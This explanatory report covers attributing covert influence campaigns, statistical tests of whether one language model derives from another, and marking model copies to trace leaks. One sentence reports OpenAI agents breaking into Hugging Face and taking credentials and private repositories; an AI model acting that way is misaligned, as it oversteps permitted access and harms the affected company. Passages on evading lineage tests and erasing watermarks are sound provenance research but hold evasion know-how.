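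### What counts as evidence of an influence campaign

A covert influence campaign tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. There is no access list to start from, since anyone can open a social media account. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, set out a framework for NATO and EU countries that many investigators now use. It covers three kinds of evidence:

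- Technical evidence concerns the infrastructure, such as internet addresses and the registration and hosting of websites.
- Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, for instance whether one group of accounts always posts and another always shares.
- Contextual evidence concerns the content and its political setting, including the language used and who would benefit.

The framework also includes a legal and ethical assessment. Pamment and Smith distinguish evidence by who can get it. Anyone can read the posts and look up a website's registration. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) explains that only the platform can see an account's creation date, its email address and the internet addresses it connects from. Governments can add intercepted messages and informants. Open-source researchers therefore often have plenty of contextual evidence but little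 technical evidence. Contextual evidence is the easiest kind to misread, however, because many people may benefit from a campaign they had nothing to do with.

Few people can check the attributions that platforms and governments make. Pamment and Smith, quoted in Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken*, argue that if these organisations want their attributions to look objective, they need open-source researchers to get better and should share more information with those researchers.

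The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, has since added an "exposure matrix", which sorts websites and accounts by their connection to a state. EUvsDisinfo, the service's project on disinformation, describes four categories:

| Category | Connection to the state | Can investigators attribute it to the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Official | A government's own channels | Yes |
| State-controlled | Outlets openly under state control | Yes |
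| State-linked | A hidden connection, which funding records or technical traces may reveal | Yes |
| State-aligned | No proven connection, but systematic agreement and similar behaviour | Not necessarily |

The hard cases could fit either of the last two rows, because an aligned account may belong to a true believer or to an agent whose funding nobody has found. Even the EEAS, a well-resourced government service, attributed only 35% of the incidents it documented in 2025 to a state, 29% to Russia and 6% to China, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council.

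### Doppelganger: from fake newspapers to the Kremlin

Doppelganger is a Russian campaign that since 2022 has used copies of well-known news websites to weaken support for Ukraine. Researchers could observe much of it without inside access. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, found that one group of accounts on X published new posts and another amplified them. EU DisinfoLab, which has tracked the campaign from early on, lists two Russian companies, Struktura and the Social Design Agency (SDA), as its alleged operators.

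Naming a company did not establish whether the Russian government was directing it. The best public evidence on this question came in 2024, when an anonymous source gave internal SDA documents to German news organisations and said someone had hacked the agency. US authorities published some of the records that September, FinChannel reported. According to the investigative outlet VSquare, an FBI agent stated in an affidavit that the SDA was under the "direction and control" of the Russian presidential administration.

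*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) studies more than 3,000 of the leaked documents and shows that the operation was far larger than the fake newspapers. Finabel (2025) reports from the study that the SDA put out about 40,000 pieces of content and 33.9 million comments between January and April 2024, which is around 280,000 comments a day.

Documents from an anonymous hacker may include forgeries or omit inconvenient pages. The American filing is some reassurance, because prosecutors would be taking a serious risk by relying on records they had not checked. Genuine documents can also contain false claims. In its papers, the SDA claims credit for a meme mocking Ukraine's president that Elon Musk shared on X, but a contractor has an incentive to exaggerate its success to its client, so the papers are better evidence of who gave the orders than of how well the campaign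 worked.

Another leak, in 2026, covers the SDA's work in 2025 and its plans for 2026. VSquare reports that it shows senior figures in the presidential administration directing operations, controlling budgets and tracking the whereabouts of the SDA's head. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, an analysis by gnidaproject, connects the administration to Storm-1516, another Russian campaign, and more tentatively to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. If the documents are genuine, they are the kind of evidence that justifies reclassifying a campaign from "aligned" to "linked", and that investigators could not have obtained by studying the campaign's posts.

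### The International Burke Institute: evidence from an AI provider

Companies that run AI models now publish their own attributions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that "very likely originated in Russia". The accounts' operators had been promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose "sovereignty index" was flattering to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to write posts and replies for X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram.

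Some of the evidence came from records only OpenAI had. The operators wrote their requests in Russian, told ChatGPT to hide linguistic signs that they were Russian, and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on users in Russia. One operator had logos made for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at several countries, then repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. These requests connected channels that might have looked independent to readers.

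OpenAI also looked at the institute's website, where outsiders can check its findings. It sampled 36 articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One piece on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. An article about Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the three-party government that Germans call the traffic-light coalition. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the phrase is almost certainly a bad machine translation.

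The Svetofor slip is good evidence that a Slavic speaker wrote the article, but it doesn't show which country the writer was in or who employed them. OpenAI's models had not generated the site's articles, so the writer may not have been one of the ChatGPT users. The case for Russia depends mostly on the account records, and OpenAI did not publish the requests or the connection data. Russian speakers live in many countries, and a VPN disguises a user's location. OpenAI may well have had better evidence, but readers can't check it.

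OpenAI did not name a sponsor. It found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles, but said it could not determine how they were connected with the operators in Russia. The published evidence would support "state-aligned" on the EEAS matrix, but no stronger category. Most of the social media posts drew few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

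A provider may occasionally see internal records like the SDA documents. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Internal reports are better evidence of who is in charge than the posts operators publish, although operators can easily keep the reports from the provider by editing them elsewhere.

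### Hamilton 68: agreement mistaken for control

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group, launched Hamilton 68, a website that showed what 600 Twitter accounts "linked to Russian influence efforts" were discussing. Many news stories relied on it. The group did not publish the list, but *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* (Alliance for Securing Democracy) acknowledged that Russia did not directly control all of the accounts. One of the three networks sampled for the website consisted of openly pro-Russian users.

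Twitter's staff examined the accounts and concluded that they were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots", according to internal messages that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in January 2023 as part of The Twitter Files. Taibbi wrote that, apart from a few accounts belonging to the Russian broadcaster RT, the list was mostly ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons, and he called the project a scam. The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied in *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard* that critics had ignored its published method, which covered accounts linked to Russian activity "wittingly or unwittingly". It told The Washington Times (2023) that it had never described the network as Russian bots and had given interviews to explain the tool's limits.

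"Scam" is too strong a word, given the published caveats. But Twitter's view of who ran the accounts deserves more weight, because Twitter could see account records that the Alliance could not. Twitter would still have missed well-disguised accounts, and it had a commercial reason to play down the problem. The phrase "wittingly or unwittingly" also amounts to accepting most of the critics' argument, because someone who unwittingly helps Russia may simply hold an opinion that suits it.

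If Russia runs 100 accounts that push a story and 10,000 genuine users push it too, an account picked at random from those pushing it has only about a 1% chance of being Russian-run. Reading the accounts' posts can't improve those odds if the genuine users post the same things. Investigators need evidence that is rare among genuine users, such as payments, instructions or a shared login.

OpenAI applied a stricter standard to a more recent operation from China. One of its accounts on X posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had already shared. OpenAI said this strengthened the impression that the two operations were connected but was not enough to establish a connection.

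## Testing whether an unidentified model derives from a known one

An investigator can compare an unidentified model with models of known origin. Developers often build on someone else's open-weight model, and many don't say which. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent model, and the site doesn't verify the parentage listed for the rest.

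A lineage test checks whether one model derives from another. Developers can derive a model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on new examples, usually far fewer than the original ones. They can also merge several models, for instance by averaging their weights, or compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation) or setting many weights to zero (pruning). All these methods leave traces of the original weights. How easily a tester can find these traces depends mainly on whether the tester has the suspect model's weights or can only send it questions.

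### Comparing the weights

Before training a new model, developers set its weights to random numbers. Two models that start from separate random numbers end up with different weights, even if they share a design and training data. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the weights of an existing model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this difference to build a statistical test for whether two models were trained independently, described in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

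Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units. A unit's position in its layer depends on the model's random starting values, and fine-tuning doesn't change it. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how often the paired units have similar positions. If the models are independent, the pairing is random, so the tester can calculate a p-value, the probability that independent models would show at least this much agreement. The tester repeats this for every layer and combines the results.

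A tester who reports only matches with a p-value below 0.001 will wrongly flag about one unrelated pair in 1,000. If the test's assumptions hold, this false positive rate follows from the mathematics, so nobody has to measure it on thousands of unrelated pairs. The p-value is not the probability that a particular pair is unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the design of Meta's Llama-7B. It identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and its fine-tuned descendant Vicuna, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to store. The test also worked on Llemma, whose further training amounted to more than a third of Llama 2's original training. But it found no relation between Llama 2 and the first Llama, both made by Meta, with p-values of 0.25 and 0.60 on two versions of the test. A model trained from a fresh random start doesn't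 match its maker's previous model, so a failure to match can't show whether two models have the same maker.

The exact test assumes that nobody has rearranged the suspect model to hide its origin. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that tolerates such changes and also works between models of different designs. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 pairs of independent models were spread out as real p-values would be. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The test's results at four stages of training ranged from 0.03 to 0.81. Many researchers would call 0.03 significant, but it is far above the value for a real descendant. The second version can also locate copied parts, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had become the layers of the smaller Llama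 3.2-3B.

A newer method is the centered residual signature, which Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, published in August 2026. Each block of a language model computes a correction and adds it to the signal passing through. Thakur and Khoury multiply the block's output weights by its input weights to get a square matrix *M*, which roughly summarises the correction. In all trained models, related or not, *M* has a large component along the identity matrix *I*, the matrix that leaves a signal unchanged. They therefore subtract it:

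*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*) / *d*) *I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of *M*'s diagonal entries, and *d* is the width of *M*. The remainder *R* differs between independently trained models. The lineage score is the average similarity between the remainders of corresponding blocks. It is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives scores for small test models with about 30 million weights.

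| Relation to the original | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits per weight | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned through a small add-on, then merged with it | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30 to 70% | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled (trained on the original's outputs) | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independent | 0.003 | 0.000 |

On full-size models, Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against the original, and CodeLlama, which had received much more additional training, scored 0.336. The highest score among seven unrelated models was 0.0004.

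This gap is very large, but the p-value is weak evidence. Thakur and Khoury calculate it by comparing the suspect with *n* unrelated models, and a suspect that outscores them all gets a p-value of at most 1/(*n* + 1). With seven models, that is 12.5%. A p-value of 1% would require 99 independently trained models with the same number of layers and width, and few designs have close to that many.

The score didn't change when Thakur and Khoury rearranged a model's internals without altering its behaviour. Some other kinds of evasion can work, though. In a small network, lowering the score to the threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

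Merged models are harder to trace because each parent contributes only part of the weights. *modelDNA* relies on most merging methods being close to weighted averages. It samples weights from the same places in every model, so a merged model's sample is roughly the same weighted average of its parents' samples, and the tool can work backwards to the mixture. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares models by how their internal signals develop from layer to layer. A merged Japanese model remained recognisably similar to all three of its parents, although most other methods showed greater similarity.

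Outsiders could compare numbat, the supposed Anthropic leak, with the largest open-weight models. A match would be strong evidence that burner22's story is false, since Anthropic is unlikely to have built its next model on a competitor's. Finding no match would be much weaker evidence that the story is true, because a forger could have trained a new model or used one that isn't public.

### Comparing answers when the weights are out of reach

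Outsiders testing a hosted model can see only its answers. Simply measuring how similar those answers are to a known model's is an unreliable way to tell whether one derives from the other. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of Amber, an unrelated model, than to those of CodeLlama, which was derived from Llama 2.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a more reliable signal. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, and descendants inherit this bias. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random, and an unrelated model has no reason to favour the passages that came late. The test works as follows:

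1. The original's developer draws a random sample of training passages and notes when each one appeared in training.
2. The developer obtains the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage. If the service returns only text, the developer estimates the probabilities from its answers.
3. The developer divides each probability by the one that an unrelated reference model assigns, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.
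4. The developer ranks the passages by this ratio and by their position in training, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.
5. A standard formula converts the correlation into a p-value.

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it conclusive. With *n* passages and a correlation *r*, the test statistic is

*t* = *r* √((*n* − 2) / (1 − *r*²))

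If *r* is 0.01, a sample of 10,000 passages gives a *t* of about 1 and a p-value of 0.16, which is weak evidence. A million passages give a *t* of about 10 and a p-value near 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on 41 descendants of OLMo and Pythia, two model families with public training data. The descendants were fine-tuned models and averages of fine-tuned models, and none were compressed copies. All 12 OLMo descendants had p-values below 10⁻⁴, and nine were below 10⁻¹³. Of the 29 Pythia descendants, 25 had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. The other four were all the smallest size tested, and three of them predicted text far worse than the original.

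These tests used about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each Pythia model and five million for each OLMo model. Heavy further training increases the number of tokens needed. After OLMo had trained on another 544 billion tokens, getting a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ took 64 million tokens of queries. For a later version trained on another 2.3 trillion, getting below 10⁻⁴ took 256 million.

The test also exposed an apparent labelling error. A commonly used Pythia model, supposedly trained on the deduplicated version of the data, instead matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

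Sometimes the tester can't query the suspect model and has only text that someone may have written with it, such as the posts of a social media account. One of two methods that Kuditipudi and colleagues tried for this case counts short phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data. It needs more text than most individual accounts provide. Even for an unmodified Pythia model, the typical p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.00026 with 19.2 million.

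The other method retrains the last part of the original model on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original than under the retrained copies. With a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens (a few hundred words) gave a typical p-value of 0.0014. That is a realistic amount of text to have as evidence, but the results varied a lot, and a quarter of the trials gave p-values of 0.06 or higher. In experiments with much smaller models, the method stopped working well once the suspect's owner had fine-tuned it on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

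All these versions of the test require the order in which the original model saw its training data. The model's developer knows this order, but companies seldom publish it for commercial models, so outsiders usually have to take the developer's result on trust. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could disclose the order for some harmless part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles, and let others run the test on that part.

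### Shared mistakes, and how much the benchmark matters

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, July 2026) describes a test that looks for wrong answers two models share and doesn't need the training order. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use shared variants to work out which text was copied from which.

One test starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 on which the original model confidently chooses the same wrong option, whatever order the options are in, and an unrelated model rarely chooses it. The tester then puts these questions to the suspect model and counts how often it makes the same mistakes. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a fine-tuned descendant matched on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model matched on ten. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the counts were 32 and 21, so most of the gap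 between the two models comes from choosing the questions well.

The main trial used 770 pairs from 56 public models, including descendants that developers had made by fine-tuning, merging, quantisation and distillation. Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. It detected 93.5% in a trial that varied the suspect models' instructions and settings, as companies do when they build a model into a product.

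A match at that threshold is about 88 times as likely for a model that derives from the original as for one that doesn't. If one of 100 anonymous models derives from the original and nothing else distinguishes them, a match is right only about 47% of the time. Zhang and colleagues warn against accusing anyone based on Stemma alone. They also assume that the suspect model's owner hasn't adapted it to evade the test, for instance by changing how it answers public exam questions.

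Error rates like these depend heavily on how the researchers set up the trial. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, which uses specially constructed prompts to reveal a model's preferences between pairs of words. In the paper's own trials, which used only the models' answers, LLMPrint detected between 81% and 98% of descendants with at most 1.5% false positives, but it detected only 7% in Stemma's benchmark. Another test, by Nikolic and colleagues, compares the next words that two models predict. It detected 91% of descendants in a September 2026 study of 176 models, with one false positive among 2,400 unrelated pairs, but only 19% in Stemma's benchmark.

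Part of the explanation is that Zhang and colleagues sent raw text to many of the original models but used a chat format for the suspect models. When they used raw text throughout, the Nikolic test ranked related pairs above unrelated ones 98.8% of the time, slightly better than Stemma's 96.5%. An investigator testing a public chatbot may be unable to choose the format, so the lower figures from mixed formats are probably closer to what they should expect. Stemma's own figures also come from its inventors' benchmark, and an independent trial might produce lower ones.

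Hu and colleagues tested deliberate evasion. An owner who knew the exact prompts could escape detection completely, but nearly all the suspect models remained detectable when the owner knew only the general method. This is a good reason to keep the prompts secret.

### Searching among many possible ancestors

Investigators often have a list of possible ancestors, and each one they test adds another chance of a false match. With 50 unrelated candidates and a false positive rate of 1% per test, the chance of at least one false match is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent.

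Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (February 2026), consider all the candidates together. They give the unidentified model and every candidate the same prompts, up to 100,000 of them, and measure how far each candidate's answers are from the unidentified model's. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they move it to a set of probable ancestors and repeat the test on the rest until no candidate passes. The final set can be empty.

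Given enough prompts, the procedure guarantees that the set will include every true ancestor on the list with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. In a trial with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. Qiu and colleagues used 455 models with up to three billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

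The guarantee limits the chance of missing an ancestor. In an accusation, the worse error is naming a model that isn't an ancestor, and the theory rules that out only if the true ancestors are clearly closer to the tested model than everything else. Models from the same family can be close without being ancestors. If the real ancestor isn't on the list, the test may well identify its nearest relative instead. The theory also doesn't cover an owner who deliberately changes the model's answers, because it accounts only for chance variation in the tester's prompts.

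### Which model came first

Most lineage tests give the same result whichever model the tester treats as the original, so a company accused of copying can reply that the accuser copied from it. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a third model from the same family, called a witness.

When two developers separately fine-tune the same parent model, they change its weights in different directions. From the parent, the directions to the two children are therefore almost unrelated. From one child, the directions to the parent and to the other child are similar, because both lead back towards the parent. If the two changes are equally large and completely unrelated, the similarity is 0 from the parent and about 0.71 from either child, where 1 means the same direction. To decide which of two disputed models is the parent, the tester compares the directions from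 each one to the other two models and picks the one with the lower similarity. In real models, the similarity averaged 0.02 from parents and 0.55 from children.

With one witness, the method correctly identified which model was the parent in 95.3% of parent and child pairs among 176 models, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. With a single witness, it correctly placed merged models after their common ancestor about 96 to 97% of the time. When Li and colleagues quantised all the models to 8 bits, single-witness accuracy was 97%. Pruning up to half of a child's weights had little effect on accuracy. The method is more likely to fail when the child has changed much less than the witness, or when both have changed in similar ways.

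These figures apply only when the tester already knows that one of the two models is the other's parent. Distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings is harder, and the method did so with 82.4% accuracy. Li and colleagues took the true relationships from what developers had declared on Hugging Face, so some labels may be wrong. They also don't claim that the method withstands deliberate tampering. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) covers whole family trees, but its method requires a list of every task on which the models were fine-tuned, which an anonymous uploader is unlikely to supply.

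### Why distillation can escape these tests

Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, without copying its weights. If the new model starts from random weights, its units inherit no positions from the existing model that a weight test could detect. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a model as independent. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distillation brought a student model's answers closer to its teacher's, but the student's lineage score was 0.002, no higher than an unrelated model's.

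Tests that compare models' answers may still detect distillation, and Stemma's benchmark counts distilled models as related to their teachers. But matching answers alone don't show whether somebody copied the weights or trained on the outputs. The difference matters because copying private weights usually takes a break-in or an insider, while anyone with an account can collect outputs. Companies that allege distillation therefore tend to rely on account records.

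### Pangu and Qwen: a correlation without an error rate

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later an entity calling itself HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which pointed to a suspicious resemblance between Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

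HonestAGI's method compares models' attention matrices, the weights that determine how a model relates words to one another. It calculates how widely the numbers in each layer's matrices are spread, then compares how that spread varies across layers in different models. Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927. HonestAGI also found a notice in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". A former employee separately alleged that Pangu reused parts of Qwen, according to a news digest in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

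The next day, Huawei denied that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's. Its Noah's Ark Lab said that Huawei had trained the model on its own Ascend chips and that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged the developers had referred to other open-source code and said they had followed the relevant standards. Somebody later deleted HonestAGI's analysis from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

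A correlation of 0.927 is strong evidence of derivation only if unrelated models rarely score that high, and the correlation doesn't show how often they do. The method reduces each matrix of millions of weights to a single number, and two models with similar designs and training methods could have similar patterns without sharing any weights. HonestAGI examined only 14 models, nine of them from Alibaba, which is far too few to establish a low false positive rate.

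The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, and Huawei has largely conceded this. It is much weaker evidence that Huawei reused the weights, because a developer can use published code to train a new model from scratch. The former employee's claim could be more valuable, but only if others can confirm who the person is and what they saw.

The published evidence therefore justifies suspicion but not a finding that Huawei copied the model. A better test is possible because both sets of weights are public. The second version of Zhu and colleagues' test compares individual units and allows for differences in size and design, so it should be able to detect any layers Huawei took from Qwen.

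### Hunter Alpha: a wrong guess about a model with a code name

AI companies sometimes test a model publicly under a code name before launching it. On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, which later carried Ox Alpha. OpenRouter described it as a "stealth model" and did not name its developer. Many users thought it was the next model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap models had caused technology shares to fall the year before.

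Several clues suggested that the anonymous chatbot came from DeepSeek. When Reuters tested it, the chatbot described itself as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese, with data up to May 2025, according to *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, a Reuters report reprinted by LexisNexis. The website Mentat said that the model's size and its capacity for long documents also matched leaked descriptions of DeepSeek's next model, but one independent tester told Reuters that the design didn't fit.

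A week later the phone and car maker Xiaomi said the model was its own. TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* reports that Hunter Alpha was an internal test version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, from a team led by Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher.

The clues suggested a large Chinese laboratory but did little to show which one. Several could have built a model of that size, and researchers take their ideas with them when they change jobs. A chatbot's description of itself is also poor evidence, because its maker can train it to say almost anything.

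A lineage test might not have helped either. Without the weights, outsiders could have compared Hunter Alpha's answers only with those of models they already had access to. If Xiaomi had trained it from scratch, there would have been no parent model to find. Outsiders might have shown that it didn't derive from DeepSeek's existing models, but DeepSeek could still have trained it from scratch.

### From the ancestor to the releaser

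Even a near-certain match doesn't identify who released the model. Zhu and colleagues tested Miqu-70B, which had leaked from the French company Mistral, and found that it was related to Meta's Llama 2-70B, again with a p-value too small for the computer to store. But Mistral, not Meta, had made Miqu, and Mistral hadn't chosen to publish it.

If several people had received identical copies of the model, Mistral could not have found the leaker by comparing the leaked file with its own copy. To identify a leaker from the weights, a developer has to give each recipient a differently marked copy before the leak.

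## Marking copies of a model so that a leak can be traced

Traitor tracing means marking each copy of a model differently so that a leak can be traced. Developers already have reason to want it, because outsiders have leaked at least two models meant for a limited group.

### Leaked weights and leaked access

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. A member of the forum 4chan soon posted them for anyone to download, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta did not deny the leak, and it asked the code-sharing site GitHub to take down a copy. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* claims that the leaker, who used the name "llamanon", had left a unique identifier code in the release. Such a code could have let Meta trace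 the copy to one approved recipient, but the magazine gave no evidence for this claim, and Meta did not confirm it.

In January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face that looked like Mistral's work. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the Miqu leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". His statement, quoted in full in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, describes the leaked copy as quantised (compressed) and watermarked.

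Mensch did not say that Mistral had used the watermark to identify the customer, although people sometimes cite Miqu as a success for traitor tracing. Every copy may have carried the same mark, which would show only that the model was Mistral's. Mistral could have found the source without the watermark, for instance if the employee confessed or if only one customer had that compressed version. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on tracing shared models, treats proving ownership, identifying the recipient and surviving modification as three distinct capabilities, and Mensch's statement establishes at most the first.

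A brief search of press reports found no confirmed leak or theft of weights in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that none happened, since a company may keep a theft quiet or, like the CIA before Vault 7, not know about it. burner22's claim about numbat is still unconfirmed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, but does not report that they took any weights.

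In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's location, which The Next Web specifies was a web address, from what they knew of Anthropic's habits. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026; SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems.

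Despite the headline, the leak gave users access to the model, and there are no reports that anyone took the weights. A mark in the weights would not have helped Anthropic find these users, because they had no copy to pass on. The supplier's account records would be a better place to look.

### Putting a mark in the weights

If recipients never cooperate, the mark can be very short. The developer can number the recipients and hide each one's number in their copy. Nine bits give 512 different numbers, enough for 500 recipients.

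The difficulty is hiding the number where a recipient can't find or erase it. A code in an accompanying file is easy to delete, so researchers put marks in the weights themselves, or in the model's answers to secret questions. (Watermarks in a model's output are a separate technique for recognising text or images.)

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, describe a scheme for models that contain many small networks, called experts. In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token to a few experts. The scheme gives every recipient a codeword of 16 symbols with four possible values each, which allows about 4.3 billion codewords. It works as follows:

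1. The developer chooses a secret trigger, such as a nonsense word, for each of the 16 positions. For each of the four values at that position, it reserves one expert that the model seldom uses.
2. It trains 64 small changes to the weights, one for each value at each position. Each change steers the router to the reserved expert when a prompt begins with the right trigger, and is trained to have little effect otherwise.
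3. For each new recipient, the developer picks a codeword and adds the 16 matching changes to the weights. This took between 0.6 and 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer for the two models that Liu and colleagues timed.
4. To read the mark in a leaked copy, the developer enters the triggers and sees which experts the router selects. It can also subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and calculate which of the 64 changes make up the difference.

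With 10,000 recipients and unaltered copies, both ways of reading the mark identified every copy tested. When the developer could see only the model's answers, it recovered the whole codeword in 234 of 240 trials by asking each copy 128 questions. The test correctly found no mark in the original versions of the five models, but five models are far too few to establish a low false positive rate.

The marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average, but one model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 67.4% to 62.7%. A company might hesitate to give customers a noticeably worse model.

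Liu and colleagues then tried to damage the marks. After fine-tuning, they could still read at least 98% of the symbols from the router. The fine-tuning was mild, at 300 training steps of two examples each, and a customer adapting a model to its own business could easily train it for much longer.

Pruning did more harm. Removing the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers left between 69% and 77% of the symbols readable from the router, still enough to identify at least 90% of copies among 10,000 recipients. Removing half the experts reduced identification to between 12% and 73%, depending on the model. The subtraction method still identified every copy, because the changes that steer the router are in a part of the model that pruning did not change. Compressing that part to 4 bits per weight left at least 84% of the symbols readable from the model's answers alone.

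Marks are easiest to read when the model file itself leaks, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu. A company secretly running a stolen copy behind its own service would be harder to catch.

Other recent schemes reduce the work needed to mark each copy. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) uses a separate network to generate the weight change for each recipient. *EmbTracker* (2026) alters only the numbers that represent a trigger word, with a different trigger for each recipient. To trace a leak, the developer tries the recipients' triggers on the suspect model and sees which ones work.

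### Secret questions and answers

A developer can also train each copy to give unusual answers to certain questions. The questions should look ordinary, or whoever runs the copy could spot and block them. An unmarked model should be unlikely to give the same answers, but training a copy to give absurd ones makes it worse at other tasks.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, mark a model with questions paired with sensible but uncommon answers. To choose an answer, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, exclude the most likely ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. This let them put 24,576 pairs into a model with eight billion parameters without a significant loss of performance. In another trial, 77% of 1,024 inserted pairs survived fine-tuning. When they inserted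 8,192, more than 60% survived.

The developer doesn't need every mark to survive. Suppose it asks *M* questions, picked each answer at random from *k* candidates, and claims a model as its own if more than *m* answers match. The chance of wrongly claiming an unmarked model is then at most

exp(−(2 / *M*)(*m* − *M* / *k*)²)

With 20 questions, three candidates for each and more than 15 matches, the risk of wrongly claiming someone else's model is about one in 1,000. With hundreds of questions, it becomes negligible. The formula assumes that the random choices stay secret, and it does not cover the risk of blaming the wrong recipient.

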